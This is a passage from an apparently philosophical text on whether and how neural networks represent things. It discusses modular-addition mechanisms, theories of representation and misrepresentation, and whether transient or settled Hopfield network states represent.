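Researchers can study instantiation more closely in a small network whose task they fully understand. In modular addition, numbers start again from zero after a fixed limit, just as a clock shows one o'clock three hours after ten. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it began to get nearly all the others right.

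According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network treats numbers as positions on a circle. It places the number $a$ at the angle $wa$, where $w=2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number. Two trigonometric identities then give the position of the sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The network gives each possible answer $c$ a score, for which a third identity is enough:

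$$\cos(w(a+b-c))=\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer. For example, adding 10 and 3 on an ordinary clock gives 1. The 10 is at 300 degrees and the 3 is at 90 degrees. The first two identities give 0.87 and 0.5, which are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, the position of 1. The third gives a score of 1 for the answer 1, 0.87 for 2 and −1 for 7.

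On a circle of 113 numbers, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbour 0.998, so one circle barely separates them. The network used five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2, because numbers that are neighbours on one circle are far apart on others.

One can write any list of 113 numbers as a sum of waves, so the fact that waves describe the network isn't by itself evidence that the network represents them. But the network needs surprisingly few, only five of the 56 possible frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also looked at the ten directions in the hidden layer's activity that supply the input to the output weights. For each direction, either $\cos(w(a+b))$ or $\sin(w(a+b))$ at one of the five frequencies explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in activity. This is stronger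 evidence than a probe would give, because the directions come from the network's own weights.

They then intervened on the network and measured the effect on its loss, which is higher the less probability the network gives to the correct answers. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss substantially, and removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Deleting the ten directions from the hidden layer's activity raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 for treating all 113 answers as equally likely. The network did not use these frequencies during the first 1,400 passes, when it was memorising its examples. The early and late networks therefore fit the rule for addition about equally well on the training pairs, although they work differently.

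### Clocks, pizzas and later revisions

Other networks seemed to add by a different method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the method above the "clock" and found that a slightly different transformer used what they called the "pizza". The pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle and works out which slice of the disc it lies in. It needs only something like an absolute value, which ordinary units compute easily, whereas the clock has to multiply its inputs. The score for an answer becomes

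$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor makes the score depend on how far apart the inputs are. On an ordinary clock, both 12 + 1 and 10 + 3 make 1, but the correct answer scores 0.97 for the first pair and 0.26 for the second. If the numbers are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, the halfway point is always the centre of the clock, whatever their sum. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one network and found that the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The network got 33% of the sums right with one circle and 91% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

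A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency in a network favours a group of candidate answers, and only the correct answer is in all the groups. The groups have no sharp boundaries, so McCracken and colleagues call the strategy approximate. The clock and the pizza are the same algorithm on this broad description but differ on a finer one, so whether a network instantiates a rule can depend on how finely the rule is stated.

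In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of trained networks, as well as models that Zhong and colleagues had published. In a clock, the combined inputs to the hidden units should lie on a circle, but in the supposed clock networks they filled a disc, as they do in the pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. Their result concerns the inputs to the hidden units, whereas Nanda and colleagues found the cosine and sine of the sum in those units' outputs. It therefore changes the account of how the network computes the sum's position on the circle, but it doesn't refute the evidence that the output layer uses that position.

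He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how the hidden units can do this together. In their networks, each hidden unit adds a wave for $a$ to a wave for $b$, both with the same frequency and the same shift $\varphi$. For their theory, they assume that the unit then squares the sum. Squaring produces the term that is needed, $\cos(w(a+b)+2\varphi)$, along with several that are not. The unit's output weights follow a wave with twice the shift, $\cos(wc+2\varphi)$. Averaged over many units with evenly spread shifts, most of the unwanted terms cancel, which leaves

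$$\tfrac12\cos(w(a+b-c))+\tfrac14\cos(w(2a-c))+\tfrac14\cos(w(2b-c))$$

The network gets the right answer even though no single unit cleanly computes the cosine of the sum. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among noisy units. When a network adds 10 and 3 modulo 23 and gives all eleven frequencies equal weight, the correct answer, 13, scores 5.25. The doubles of the inputs, 20 and 6, score about 2.4, and every other number scores −0.5.

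*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a quite different network, an image generator, to produce a picture of the sum of two pictured numbers. The network's hidden activity again matched the trigonometric addition identities. But *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training won't necessarily discover waves just because waves can solve the task. It also criticises earlier theory for assuming that waves were the right way to describe the weights, and tries instead to derive the waves from the statistics of the training data.

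### What the network does with the identity

The trigonometric identities are true for all numbers, so any behaviour is consistent with them. The network's answers fit the rule for modular addition, and experiments can test whether the network computes those answers using the quantities in the identities.

The evidence for the third identity is about as good as the evidence for the calculator's carrying wire. Directions in the hidden layer hold the cosine and sine of the sum, the output weights hold the cosine and sine of each possible answer, and the network multiplies and adds them as in the identity. Deleting those directions ruins its performance. The case for the first two identities is weaker. If the later accounts are right, no component multiplies $\cos(wa)$ by $\cos(wb)$ on its own. The product appears in the output of many units, mixed with other terms that largely cancel, and the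 units together instantiate these identities approximately.

Nobody has found any of the identities written down in the network in a form that it reads. The computer does store and read the weights, but they resemble a table of sines and cosines, which contains no instructions for combining its entries. The computer also reads instructions for combining weights with activations, but these would be the same if the network had learned something else. As in Dennett's chess program, the machine reads one set of rules and thereby conforms to another. Even a language model that can recite the schoolbook rule for carrying may add in some other way.

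According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the network's algorithm represents numbers as rotations. The network could do this without representing the identity, just as the calculator can represent 6 and 7 without representing the rule for carrying.

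## What makes an internal state a representation for the system

The claim that a network represents numbers as positions on a circle depends on what counts as a representation. Most philosophers start from the idea that a representation has to do something for the system that contains it. In their 2026 review, Baker and colleagues separate four things that researchers may mean by this: that an internal state carries information about something, that the information is useful for the system's tasks, that it is in a format other parts of the system can use, and that those parts do use it.

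Baker and colleagues use the four aspects to sort existing views and don't combine them into a definition. Computer scientists often use the term loosely and require only information, while many philosophers also require actual use. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, the team asked visitors to their poster which notion they had in mind when thinking about representations and which they used in their papers. Some visitors thought in terms of actual use but published on usable information, and nobody reported the reverse.

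### From information to use

A state carries information about a feature if knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This condition is easy to meet. A person's heart rate carries information about how excited she is, and green leaves carry information about past sunlight. A state also rarely carries information about only one feature. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond where a bright patch meets a dark one. Their activity carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and texture.

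Whether a state is useful depends on the task. A rat looking for food in a maze normally has no use for a state that tracks the texture of the walls, but the texture would matter if the rat could climb out. The researcher usually decides how to describe the rat's task, so she also influences which of its states count as useful.

Format matters because a system can contain information that it can't yet use. The retina's output contains the information that a cup is on the table, but the brain needs several more stages of processing to make it easily available. Those stages can't add information about the image to what the retina sent. They can only put it into a better format, and they often lose some of it. Researchers commonly test the format with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum, on the assumption that the next stage can do about as much, though it may be able to do more or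 less than that.

Baker and colleagues illustrate actual use with a person who watches a field of moving dots and judges their overall direction. Many states in her nervous system carry information about the direction of single dots or clusters, but perhaps only a few of them affect her judgement. Pohl and colleagues explain why correlations can't identify those few. Activity may spill over from one brain area into another, and the second area then correlates with both the dots and the judgement without contributing to the judgement. An intervention gives much better evidence. In 1990, Salzman and colleagues electrically stimulated monkeys' neurons that respond to one direction of motion, and the monkeys' reports shifted towards that direction.

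A strict requirement of actual use would exclude some states that may be important for explaining how a system learns. For example, someone may memorise a foreign phrase by its sound and only later learn enough of the language to understand it. At first she makes little use of the stored pattern, so the requirement would exclude it.

### Two hidden units

A very small network shows how far information and use can come apart. It has two inputs, $x$ and $z$, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. One hidden unit copies $x$ and the other copies $z$. The network's task is to report $x$, and its output is

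$$y = 1\cdot h_1 + 0\cdot h_2,\qquad h_1=x,\quad h_2=z$$

A probe on $h_2$ reads $z$ perfectly. Pohl and colleagues use two measures of how well a response tracks a feature. Sensitivity is the information the two share divided by the total uncertainty about the feature, and specificity is that shared information divided by the total variability of the response. Here all three quantities are 1 bit, so $h_2$ scores 1, the maximum, on both measures. But changing $h_2$ from 0 to 1, or to 1,000, doesn't change the output. This network doesn't use $h_2$, even though the label "$z$" is accurate. A second program or a later version of the same network could make good use of it.

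Now suppose the weight on $h_2$ is 0.5. When $x$ and $z$ are both 1, the output is 1.5, and if the researcher sets $h_2$ to 0, the output falls to 1. This shows that the output depends on $h_2$, but not that the dependence is useful. If the task is still to report $x$, then $h_2$ makes the answer wrong whenever $z$ is 1. If the task is to compute $x+0.5z$, the network needs $h_2$. The weights are the same in both cases, so the researcher can't tell from them alone which task the network has.

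The experiment also doesn't establish what $h_2$ represents. The car unit's input had the same ambiguity, since it could have signalled dark discs rather than wheels. The experiment also doesn't show that $h_2$ can be wrong, because $h_2$ has so far been a perfect copy.

A unit can carry information about $z$ and affect the output without the network using that information. Suppose that $h_1=x+z$, $h_2=x-z$ and $y=0.5h_1+0.5h_2$. Both units carry information about $z$, and changing either one changes the output. But the two contributions of $z$ cancel, so $y$ always equals $x$. To discover this, a researcher has to raise $h_1$ and lower $h_2$ by the same amount. This changes the value of $z$ that the two units jointly indicate, but not the value of $x$, and the output stays the same.

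### Harding's three conditions

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns these distinctions into tests. She divides a system into an upstream part, which converts an input $s$ into a list of activations $h(s)$, and a downstream part, which converts $h(s)$ into an output. The task $D$ is a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. The activations represent a property $Z$ if they carry information about $Z$, if the system uses this information to perform the task, and if the activations for a particular input could misrepresent $Z$.

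The information that the activations $h$ carry about $Z$ is

$$I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ and $H(Z\mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the activations. A probe's average loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a noun is singular or plural, and a probe achieves a loss of 0.2 bits on new examples, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.

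To test for use, the researcher applies an intervention $a$ that makes a probe for $Z$ less certain but leaves probes for every other property $Y$ roughly as they were:

$$H\big(g_Z(a(h(s)))\big)>H\big(g_Z(h(s))\big)$$
$$D_{KL}\big(g_Y(h(s))\,\|\,g_Y(a(h(s)))\big)\approx 0$$

Here $g_Z$ and $g_Y$ are the probes' predictions, and $D_{KL}$ measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If the system uses the information, removing it should make the output worse in the expected way. In Harding's example, a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If the model uses information about number and the intervention removes it, each verb should get a probability of about 50%. A shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would suggest that the researcher had disturbed something else.

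The two-unit network passes this test when the weight on $h_2$ is 0.5 and the task is to compute $x+0.5z$. Setting $h_2$ to 0.5 puts a suitable probe for $z$ at its decision threshold and doesn't affect a probe for $x$. When both inputs are 1, the output drops from 1.5 to 1.25, halfway between the correct answers for the two values of $z$. With a weight of 0, the output doesn't change. In the version where the contributions cancel, changing one unit alone violates the second requirement because it also changes the output of a probe for $x$.

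Misrepresentation needs a different intervention, which moves the probe's prediction closer to the true label $p_Z(s)$ and again leaves other properties alone:

$$D_{KL}\big(p_Z(s)\,\|\,g_Z(a(h(s)))\big)<D_{KL}\big(p_Z(s)\,\|\,g_Z(h(s))\big)$$

If shifting the activations towards the correct value of $Z$ improves the output as expected, the original activations misrepresented $Z$. Harding imagines that the language model BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects that the model treats "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher shifts the activations towards "noun". If the suspicion is right, the model should now rate the sentence as more acceptable. Likewise, if a fault left $h_2$ at 0 when $z$ was 1, setting $h_2$ to 1 would repair the output.

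No experiment can fully satisfy these definitions, because they refer to every probe that could plausibly stand in for how the downstream part extracts the information, and to every other property the activations might carry. Harding regards them as an ideal that real experiments approach to different degrees. She also stipulates the task, which is reasonable for a researcher testing a network, but this leaves open what makes a task the system's own.

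### Where the error comes from

In one common sense, information is never false. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) defines it as whatever one can learn from a thing's causal history. A rock carries information in this sense, just as a thermometer does. A broken thermometer still carries information about its own breakdown, but it gives the wrong temperature. According to the *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, brain scientists tend not to treat neural activity that correlates with a stimulus as capable of error.

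A brain region that treats an electrical outlet as a face is an example of what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. We can redescribe any such error as a correct response by adding the mistaken case to what the state represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives the example of someone who takes a horse for a dog in poor light. If the person's internal state represents "dog, or horse in poor light", then the response was correct.

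The same problem arises for a network whose mechanism we understand completely. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task in which a system is given two pairs of objects and has to say whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, also holds within the second. The paper's hand-built network compares the members of a pair using two hidden units. One holds $x_1-x_2$ and the other $x_2-x_1$, with negative values set to zero, so both units are 0 exactly when the pair matches. Neither unit is enough alone, because the first is also 0 whenever $x_2$ is larger and the second whenever $x_1$ is larger, so the vehicle for "same" is the two units together.

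Suppose a trained network follows this method almost perfectly but treats one mismatched pair as a match. It seems natural to say that it misrepresents the pair. But a slightly different method, with this exception built in, would describe the network perfectly, and by that description the network makes no error. Geiger and colleagues point out that calling this a misrepresentation requires preferring the less accurate description. They suggest two reasons to prefer it. A larger system may treat the answer as a mistake and tend to correct it, or the simpler method may better predict what the network will do with new inputs. The first reason applies during training, because the learning procedure changes the weights after a wrong answer. Once the weights are fixed, nothing corrects the network, so this reason no longer applies unless past correction still counts.

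Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, avoids the problem by leaving error out of the conditions for representation. For Yetman, it is enough that a state carries information about a feature, that the system can exploit this information, that doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the state plays a causal role in the mechanism. Yetman argues that misrepresentation doesn't explain failure by itself. A driver who stays on the highways will get around Toronto with a map that is wrong about all the smaller streets, and someone who consistently holds a correct map upside down will get lost. This is true, but it shows only that success also depends on how a system uses a representation, and the highway example still relies on the map being wrong about the smaller streets.

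### Consumers and their history

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes theories that explain a state's content by its causes from theories that explain it by its effects. Theories of the second kind can appeal to a consumer, which is whatever part of the system uses the state. If the consumer has a job, the state is wrong when the world doesn't meet the conditions the consumer needs to do that job in the normal way.

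The philosopher Fred Dretske made famous the case of bacteria in northern waters that contain tiny magnets. The magnets align with the earth's magnetic field and steer the bacteria down, away from the oxygen near the surface that would kill them. If someone moves the bacteria to the southern hemisphere, the magnets still track the field correctly but steer them up towards the oxygen. Ruth Millikan argues that what the magnet's direction represents depends on what the swimming mechanism needs. Natural selection preserved that mechanism because it took the bacteria to water with little oxygen. On her view, the magnet's direction therefore represents where that water is, and does so incorrectly in the southern hemisphere.

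Dretske's own account gives more weight to what a state indicates. A state represents something if it came to control behaviour because it indicated that thing. The bacteria are harder to classify on this account, because in the north their magnets indicated both the direction of the field and the way to safer water. Both accounts have an answer to the disjunction problem, since a state can have the job of indicating dogs even if horses sometimes set it off, but the accounts may differ on what that job is.

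Theories that rely on evolutionary history have trouble with systems that didn't evolve. Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact copy of a person, the Swampman. On a strict evolutionary theory, nothing in the copy's head is about anything. Nicholas Shea accepts this for the first moments, but as Landau and Keren explain, he thinks the copy's states can acquire content once it interacts with its surroundings and learns from success and failure. In Shea's theory, learning and design can provide the functions that evolution provides for animals, so a trained network can have representations.

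A Swampman case for networks would involve two networks with identical weights, one trained to recognise dogs and the other produced by luck from a random number generator. Every probe and every intervention would give the same results in both. On Shea's account, only the trained network would represent dogs at first. This is odd if we talk about representations in order to predict the next output, because a network's history makes no difference to that. It is less odd if we do so in order to say that an output is mistaken, since nothing gave the random network a function it could fail to perform. Functions are harder to assign to language models, because engineers first train them to predict text and then tune them in other ways, and users give them tasks that neither stage rewarded. Harding leaves open which of these processes determines their functions.

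*What are representations for?* (Cao, 2022) lists four notions of representation, one of which covers anything that plays a particular functional role, such as carrying information for a user. Elsewhere Cao adds a condition that an experimenter can test without knowing a system's history. As Yetman reports, she expects changes to a representation to alter behaviour "in intelligible ways relating to the putative content". Baker and colleagues give the example of a frog catching prey. A stroke might disrupt this behaviour, while stimulating just the right neurons might make the frog snap at a worm that isn't there, and only the second effect makes sense in terms of what the neurons stand for.

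Baker and colleagues use "user" to mean whatever consumes the state, which need not be a little person inside the head who looks at the representations. The user of a rat's map of a maze may be the whole rat or one part of its brain. The user can also be outside the system. If engineers use someone's brain waves as a password, the waves identify her to a computer, regardless of what they did in her brain. A scientist who feeds a network's activations into a second program is in the same position as these engineers.

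### Is use too easy to come by?

The philosopher William Ramsey objects that many of the states scientists call representations are merely links in a causal chain. He calls them receptors, because they respond reliably to some condition and then cause something else. He compares them to the firing pin of a gun, which moves when someone pulls the trigger and makes the gun go off. The pin carries information about the trigger, and the next stage "uses" it, but nobody would say that the pin represents the pulling of the trigger. In a 2017 passage that Yetman quotes, Ramsey complains that researchers now treat practically any causal intermediary in a neural network as a representation, and calls the result "utterly vacuous".

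Consumer-based accounts don't easily exclude the firing pin. If someone pushes the pin forward by hand, the gun fires, as it would if someone pulled the trigger. That effect makes sense if the pin stands for a pulled trigger, so the pin meets Cao's condition, and the condition is not enough to exclude it. Appealing to history doesn't clearly help either. The designers put the pin there because it moves when someone pulls the trigger, and a gun that fires when its owner drops it has malfunctioned. A defender of Millikan, Dretske or Shea can reply that the pin's job is to strike the cartridge, not to give any other part information about the trigger. But Ramsey could likewise say that a hidden unit's job is to pass on a number, not to give other units information about anything.

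Yetman's requirement of robust behaviour is a better reply. In an example Yetman borrows from Shea, a squirrel reaches a bird feeder from many starting points and despite various obstacles. A description of its muscles and nerves would be different each time, but a description of where the squirrel represents the feeder as being covers every case. A mechanical description of the firing pin, by contrast, already covers every case, so saying that the pin represents the trigger adds nothing. The same requirement limits what a representation is about. A street map carries information about the ink its printer had in stock, but a driver using the map does nothing that depends on the ink, so the map doesn't represent it for her.

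By this standard, $h_2$ is closer to the firing pin than to the squirrel's map, even with a weight of 0.5. The network always multiplies it by the same number and adds the result, so we learn little more from "$h_2$ represents $z$" than that the output rises with $z$. The claim would be stronger if the network added $z$ to one answer, ignored it for another, and combined it with a third input to solve a new problem. On this view, the degree to which a state is a representation for the system depends on how much the consumer can do with it. Ramsey is more willing to accept internal maps and models, where the system relies on a similarity between the structure of its state and the structure of what it represents.

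### Searle and Egan on the observer

All these accounts assume that a state can stand for something without anyone interpreting it. John Searle denied this for computers. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he argued that on the usual definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its molecules' movements would match the program's steps. He conceded that a stricter definition might exclude the wall. His deeper objection was that nothing in physics makes a voltage a 0 or a 1. It counts as a 0 or a 1 only because someone treats it that way, just as paper is money only because people treat it as money.

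The wall example has a counterpart in neural networks. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about networks that solve a given task and meet a few other mild conditions, such as being large enough. If the mappings between a network's states and an algorithm's steps can be arbitrarily complex, every such network implements every algorithm for the task. Sutter and colleagues found these mappings very hard to construct in practice. Geiger and colleagues accept the mappings as implementations in a minimal sense but doubt that they explain much. A good explanation should also predict new cases. A child who compares pairs of shapes and faces by the two-step method should be able to do the same with arrows, but a mapping tailored to the old examples gives no reason to expect this.

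Searle's argument doesn't affect the difference between the two versions of $h_2$. Changing the physical state that we call $h_2$ changes the output when the weight is 0.5 but not when it is 0, however anyone interprets the voltages. His argument challenges only the further claim that the state means $z$. No intervention could refute him on that point, because he can accept the result and deny that it involves meaning. Refuting him would require a physical fact that settles what a state stands for without an interpreter. Consumer theorists offer the history of selection as such a fact. Searle replies that functions are also relative to observers. He accepts as a fact that the heart pumps blood, but says we call this its function because we value survival. He does believe that conscious minds have meaning of their own, so evidence that a machine was conscious would be relevant to his view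 of that machine, though not to his view of computation.

Frances Egan takes a more moderate position in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). She accepts that the internal states cognitive scientists call representations are real and have effects. In a theory of early vision, for example, the claim that certain cells compute a particular mathematical function of the light reaching the eye is part of the theory proper. She calls the claim that the cells represent edges a gloss, which connects the mathematics to the animal's success in its surroundings. In different surroundings, the same cells could compute the same function but deserve a different gloss.

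This would explain why some disputes about content last so long. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have known for decades which part of a frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the snap at prey, but still disagree about whether its activity represents food or small moving objects. On Egan's view, a biologist explaining how frogs feed themselves can choose "food", one explaining how the detector works can choose "small moving object", and neither has missed a fact about the frog. The gloss still has to fit what the cells or units do, so nobody could reasonably gloss $h_2$ in the two-unit network as standing for $x$.

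Egan's view would be hard to defend if a state had one content that was right for every legitimate purpose, or if content explained something that the mathematics and the facts about the environment did not. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, come close to claiming the first. They hold that trained networks contain explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract, and that a researcher's explanation is faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations. But a match would show only that the researcher had found the right states and the right order of steps, and Egan already accepts that such states exist.

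Evidence about how to divide networks into features is more favourable to her. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) describe how a popular method finds coarser or finer features depending on the researcher's settings, and there is no principled way to choose between the results. Williams and colleagues question whether a true set of features exists, though many researchers take the variation as a sign that they haven't found it yet. They also suggest that a division that helps researchers control a network's outputs may differ from one that helps them understand how it generalises.

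## The argument that only settled states of a network represent

A Hopfield network may go through dozens of patterns before it settles, and the rest of a larger system may act only on the last one. If a representation has to make a difference to the system that contains it, this suggests that only the last pattern represents anything. A network that recognises a face might represent the face only once it has settled, even if a researcher can easily label the earlier patterns.

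The argument for this view has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A state is apt for interpretation as a representation only if it has a stable content that something in the system responds to.
2. A network merely passes through its transient states, and nothing in the system responds to any of them as a whole.
3. When researchers describe transient states in concept words, the words are the researchers' own approximations.
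4. Settled states are stable and distinct from one another, and they drive what the system does next.
5. So settled states, such as recognitions, may represent, and the stages before them do not.

If a representation needs a stable content that something responds to, and nothing responds to transient states, then transient states don't represent. The premise about concept words isn't needed to rule them out. It only explains why labels can still seem to fit them. Settled states are supposed to meet the requirement, but that may not be enough to make them representations, so the conclusion is only that they "may" represent.

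### A network that recalls a robin

A tiny Hopfield network makes the argument concrete. Its units take the values +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, as they do in Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983), in *'Unlearning' has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*. Suppose that six units stand for six features of a bird, with +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no": a red breast, a brown back, a thin beak, webbed feet, a long neck, and a habit of swimming. A robin has the first three features and lacks the others. To store this pattern, the designer sets the weight between any two units to the product of their values in it:

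$$w_{ij}=p_i\,p_j,\qquad E=-\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\,s_i\,s_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the value of unit $i$ in the stored pattern. The energy $E$ is the same sum as in the earlier three-unit example, now over 15 pairs of units. A pair adds −1 to the energy if both units match the robin pattern or both differ from it, and +1 if only one of them matches.

The network starts from a poor glimpse of a robin, with the beak and swimming units wrong. Eight pairs are mixed, meaning they contain one right and one wrong unit, and seven are not, so the energy is 8 − 7 = 1. A procedure then visits the units in random order and gives each one the sign of its total input. If it visits the beak unit first, that unit receives a total of 3 from the other five and changes to +1. Only five pairs are now mixed, and the energy is 5 − 10 = −5. When the procedure visits the swimming unit, that unit receives −5 and changes to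 −1. All six units are now right, the energy is −15, and further visits change nothing.

| State | Breast | Back | Beak | Feet | Neck | Swims | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| Middle | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −5 |
| Settled | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −15 |

Read feature by feature, the middle state describes a robin that swims. But nobody stored a swimming robin, and the network reached this state only because of the order in which the procedure happened to visit the units. If it had visited the swimming unit first, the middle state would have described a robin without a thin beak, although the starting glimpse and the final state would have been the same.

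No unit responds to the idea of a swimming robin either. The beak unit received a total of 3 because one of the other five units was wrong, and its total would have been the same whichever one that was. Hopfield's (1982) example of recall in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* makes transient states look even less meaningful. He writes that an ideal memory could retrieve a physics reference by Kramers and Wannier from the fragment "Vannier, (1941)". A reference that is still half garbled partway through recall may not identify any article.

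These points favour the argument, but they don't yet give the settled state an advantage, because nothing in the six-unit network responds to the complete robin pattern as a whole either. The network has to be connected to something else before anything can respond to the whole pattern.

### Thought as a series of settled states

In *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models* (1986), Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues used settling to explain how a network could have a train of thought. ("PDP" stands for parallel distributed processing, then a common name for such networks.) One example is the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that seems to face left at one moment and right at the next. Their network has two units for each corner of the drawing, one for that corner in a left-facing cube and one for the same corner in a right-facing cube. Units for neighbouring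 corners of the same cube excite each other, and units for conflicting readings inhibit each other. The 16 units have 65,536 possible on-off patterns, but with weak input the network nearly always stops at one of two, a complete left-facing cube or a complete right-facing one. Rumelhart and colleagues describe the network as having "settled into an interpretation".

They guess that settling takes a few tenths of a second in a person and that the result lasts for about half a second. Within half a second, a great many units adjust to one another in parallel. Over several seconds, the system goes through a series of settled states, which is how they explain serial thought.

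Something has to move the system on from each settled state, and several sources of new input have been suggested. The world may change on its own, or the person's action may change it, as when a move in a game leads to a reply. The input can also be imagined. Rumelhart and colleagues built two networks for tic-tac-toe, one to choose moves and the other to predict the replies, and together they could play out a game internally.

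They explain arithmetic in a similar way. Few people can see at a glance what 343 times 822 is. But someone who writes one number above the other can see that the first digit to write down is a 6, and having it on the paper helps her see the next step. On this account, working with symbols is largely a series of recognitions, each of which changes what the person has to recognise next.

This is good evidence that settled states drive what happens next, but not that the states before them represent nothing. Rumelhart and colleagues treat every unit in such a network as a hypothesis, for instance that a certain corner is at the front, and the unit is still a hypothesis while the network is settling. They also suggest that the contents of consciousness correspond to the average activity of a large set of units over a few hundred milliseconds. When settling is slow, the average covers several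 different patterns, and they expect the person to have a "fuzzy" impression, but this would still be an impression of something, such as a cube.

### O'Brien and Opie's stricter view

O'Brien and Opie (1999), in *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*, hold that a network represents something explicitly only when it has a stable pattern of activity. Information is explicit, in their sense, when each item has a physical state of its own. The weights also hold information, but not explicitly, because each weight contributes to many different patterns. O'Brien and Opie also hold that every stable pattern of activity in the brain is a conscious experience. Opie (1998), in *Consciousness*, calls this a vehicle theory because it explains experience by what the brain's representations are, rather than by what the brain does with them, as a process theory would.

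O'Brien and Opie argue partly from firing rates. A neuron that fires every 20 milliseconds has a rate of 50 times a second, but it has no rate at a single instant. While a network is settling, its neurons are still adjusting the timing of their firing, so O'Brien and Opie think there is "no determinate pattern of activation" for anyone to interpret. They also argue that "stability begets stability" when networks communicate, because a network can settle only if its input holds steady, and that input is usually another network's output.

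They also compare networks with symbolic programs. In a symbolic program, information that could be derived has no effect until the program derives it and writes it down. Explaining thinking this way therefore requires many intermediate representations. In a network, the weights guide every update directly. The weights and the update rule fully explain how the six-unit network gets from the poor glimpse to the robin, without any mention of a robin that swims. This is the best reason for denying content to transient states, because it shows that the explanation doesn't need such content. It isn't conclusive, since the weights and the update rule also explain the settled state without any mention of robins.

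The point about firing rates is less useful for artificial networks. When a computer runs the six-unit network, the middle state is a list of six exact numbers, as definite as the settled state. O'Brien and Opie accept that a simulation gives every unit an exact value at every step, but regard this as an idealisation. They also deny that a simulated network has stable activation patterns in the sense that matters to them, just as a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane. On that view, a network simulated on an ordinary computer has no explicit representations of this kind, even after it settles.

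In a commentary printed with the article, Dennett and his colleague Chris Westbury saw no reason why stability should matter less in a simulated network. O'Brien and Opie answered that a simulated wing generates no lift. The comparison is less convincing for representation than for lift, because a second program can use the six settled values to name the bird whether they come from a computer's memory or from six physical units. In artificial networks, then, the argument has to rest on what responds to a state rather than on whether the state is definite.

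### How long a state has to last

O'Brien and Opie called a pattern stable if its neurons fire simultaneously at a constant rate. Several commentators objected that this means little without a timescale. O'Brien and Opie agreed and suggested tens of milliseconds.

By that standard, a transient state can be stable. In Hopfield's model, each unit updates its state at random moments, based on its input. In the middle state, only the swimming unit would change if updated, so the middle state lasts until that unit's next update. If each unit updates ten times a second on average, the middle state lasts about 100 milliseconds on average.

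Some networks never settle but have a regular pattern over time. Hopfield tested networks in which the weight from one unit to another could differ from the weight in the opposite direction. Most runs ended in a stable state, but some alternated between two patterns, and others wandered among a small group of similar ones. Dennett and Westbury point out that whether such a network looks stable depends on how another network samples it. If the second network samples an alternating network only at every other step, it always receives the same pattern. They conclude that stability is as much a property of the sampler as of the network it samples.

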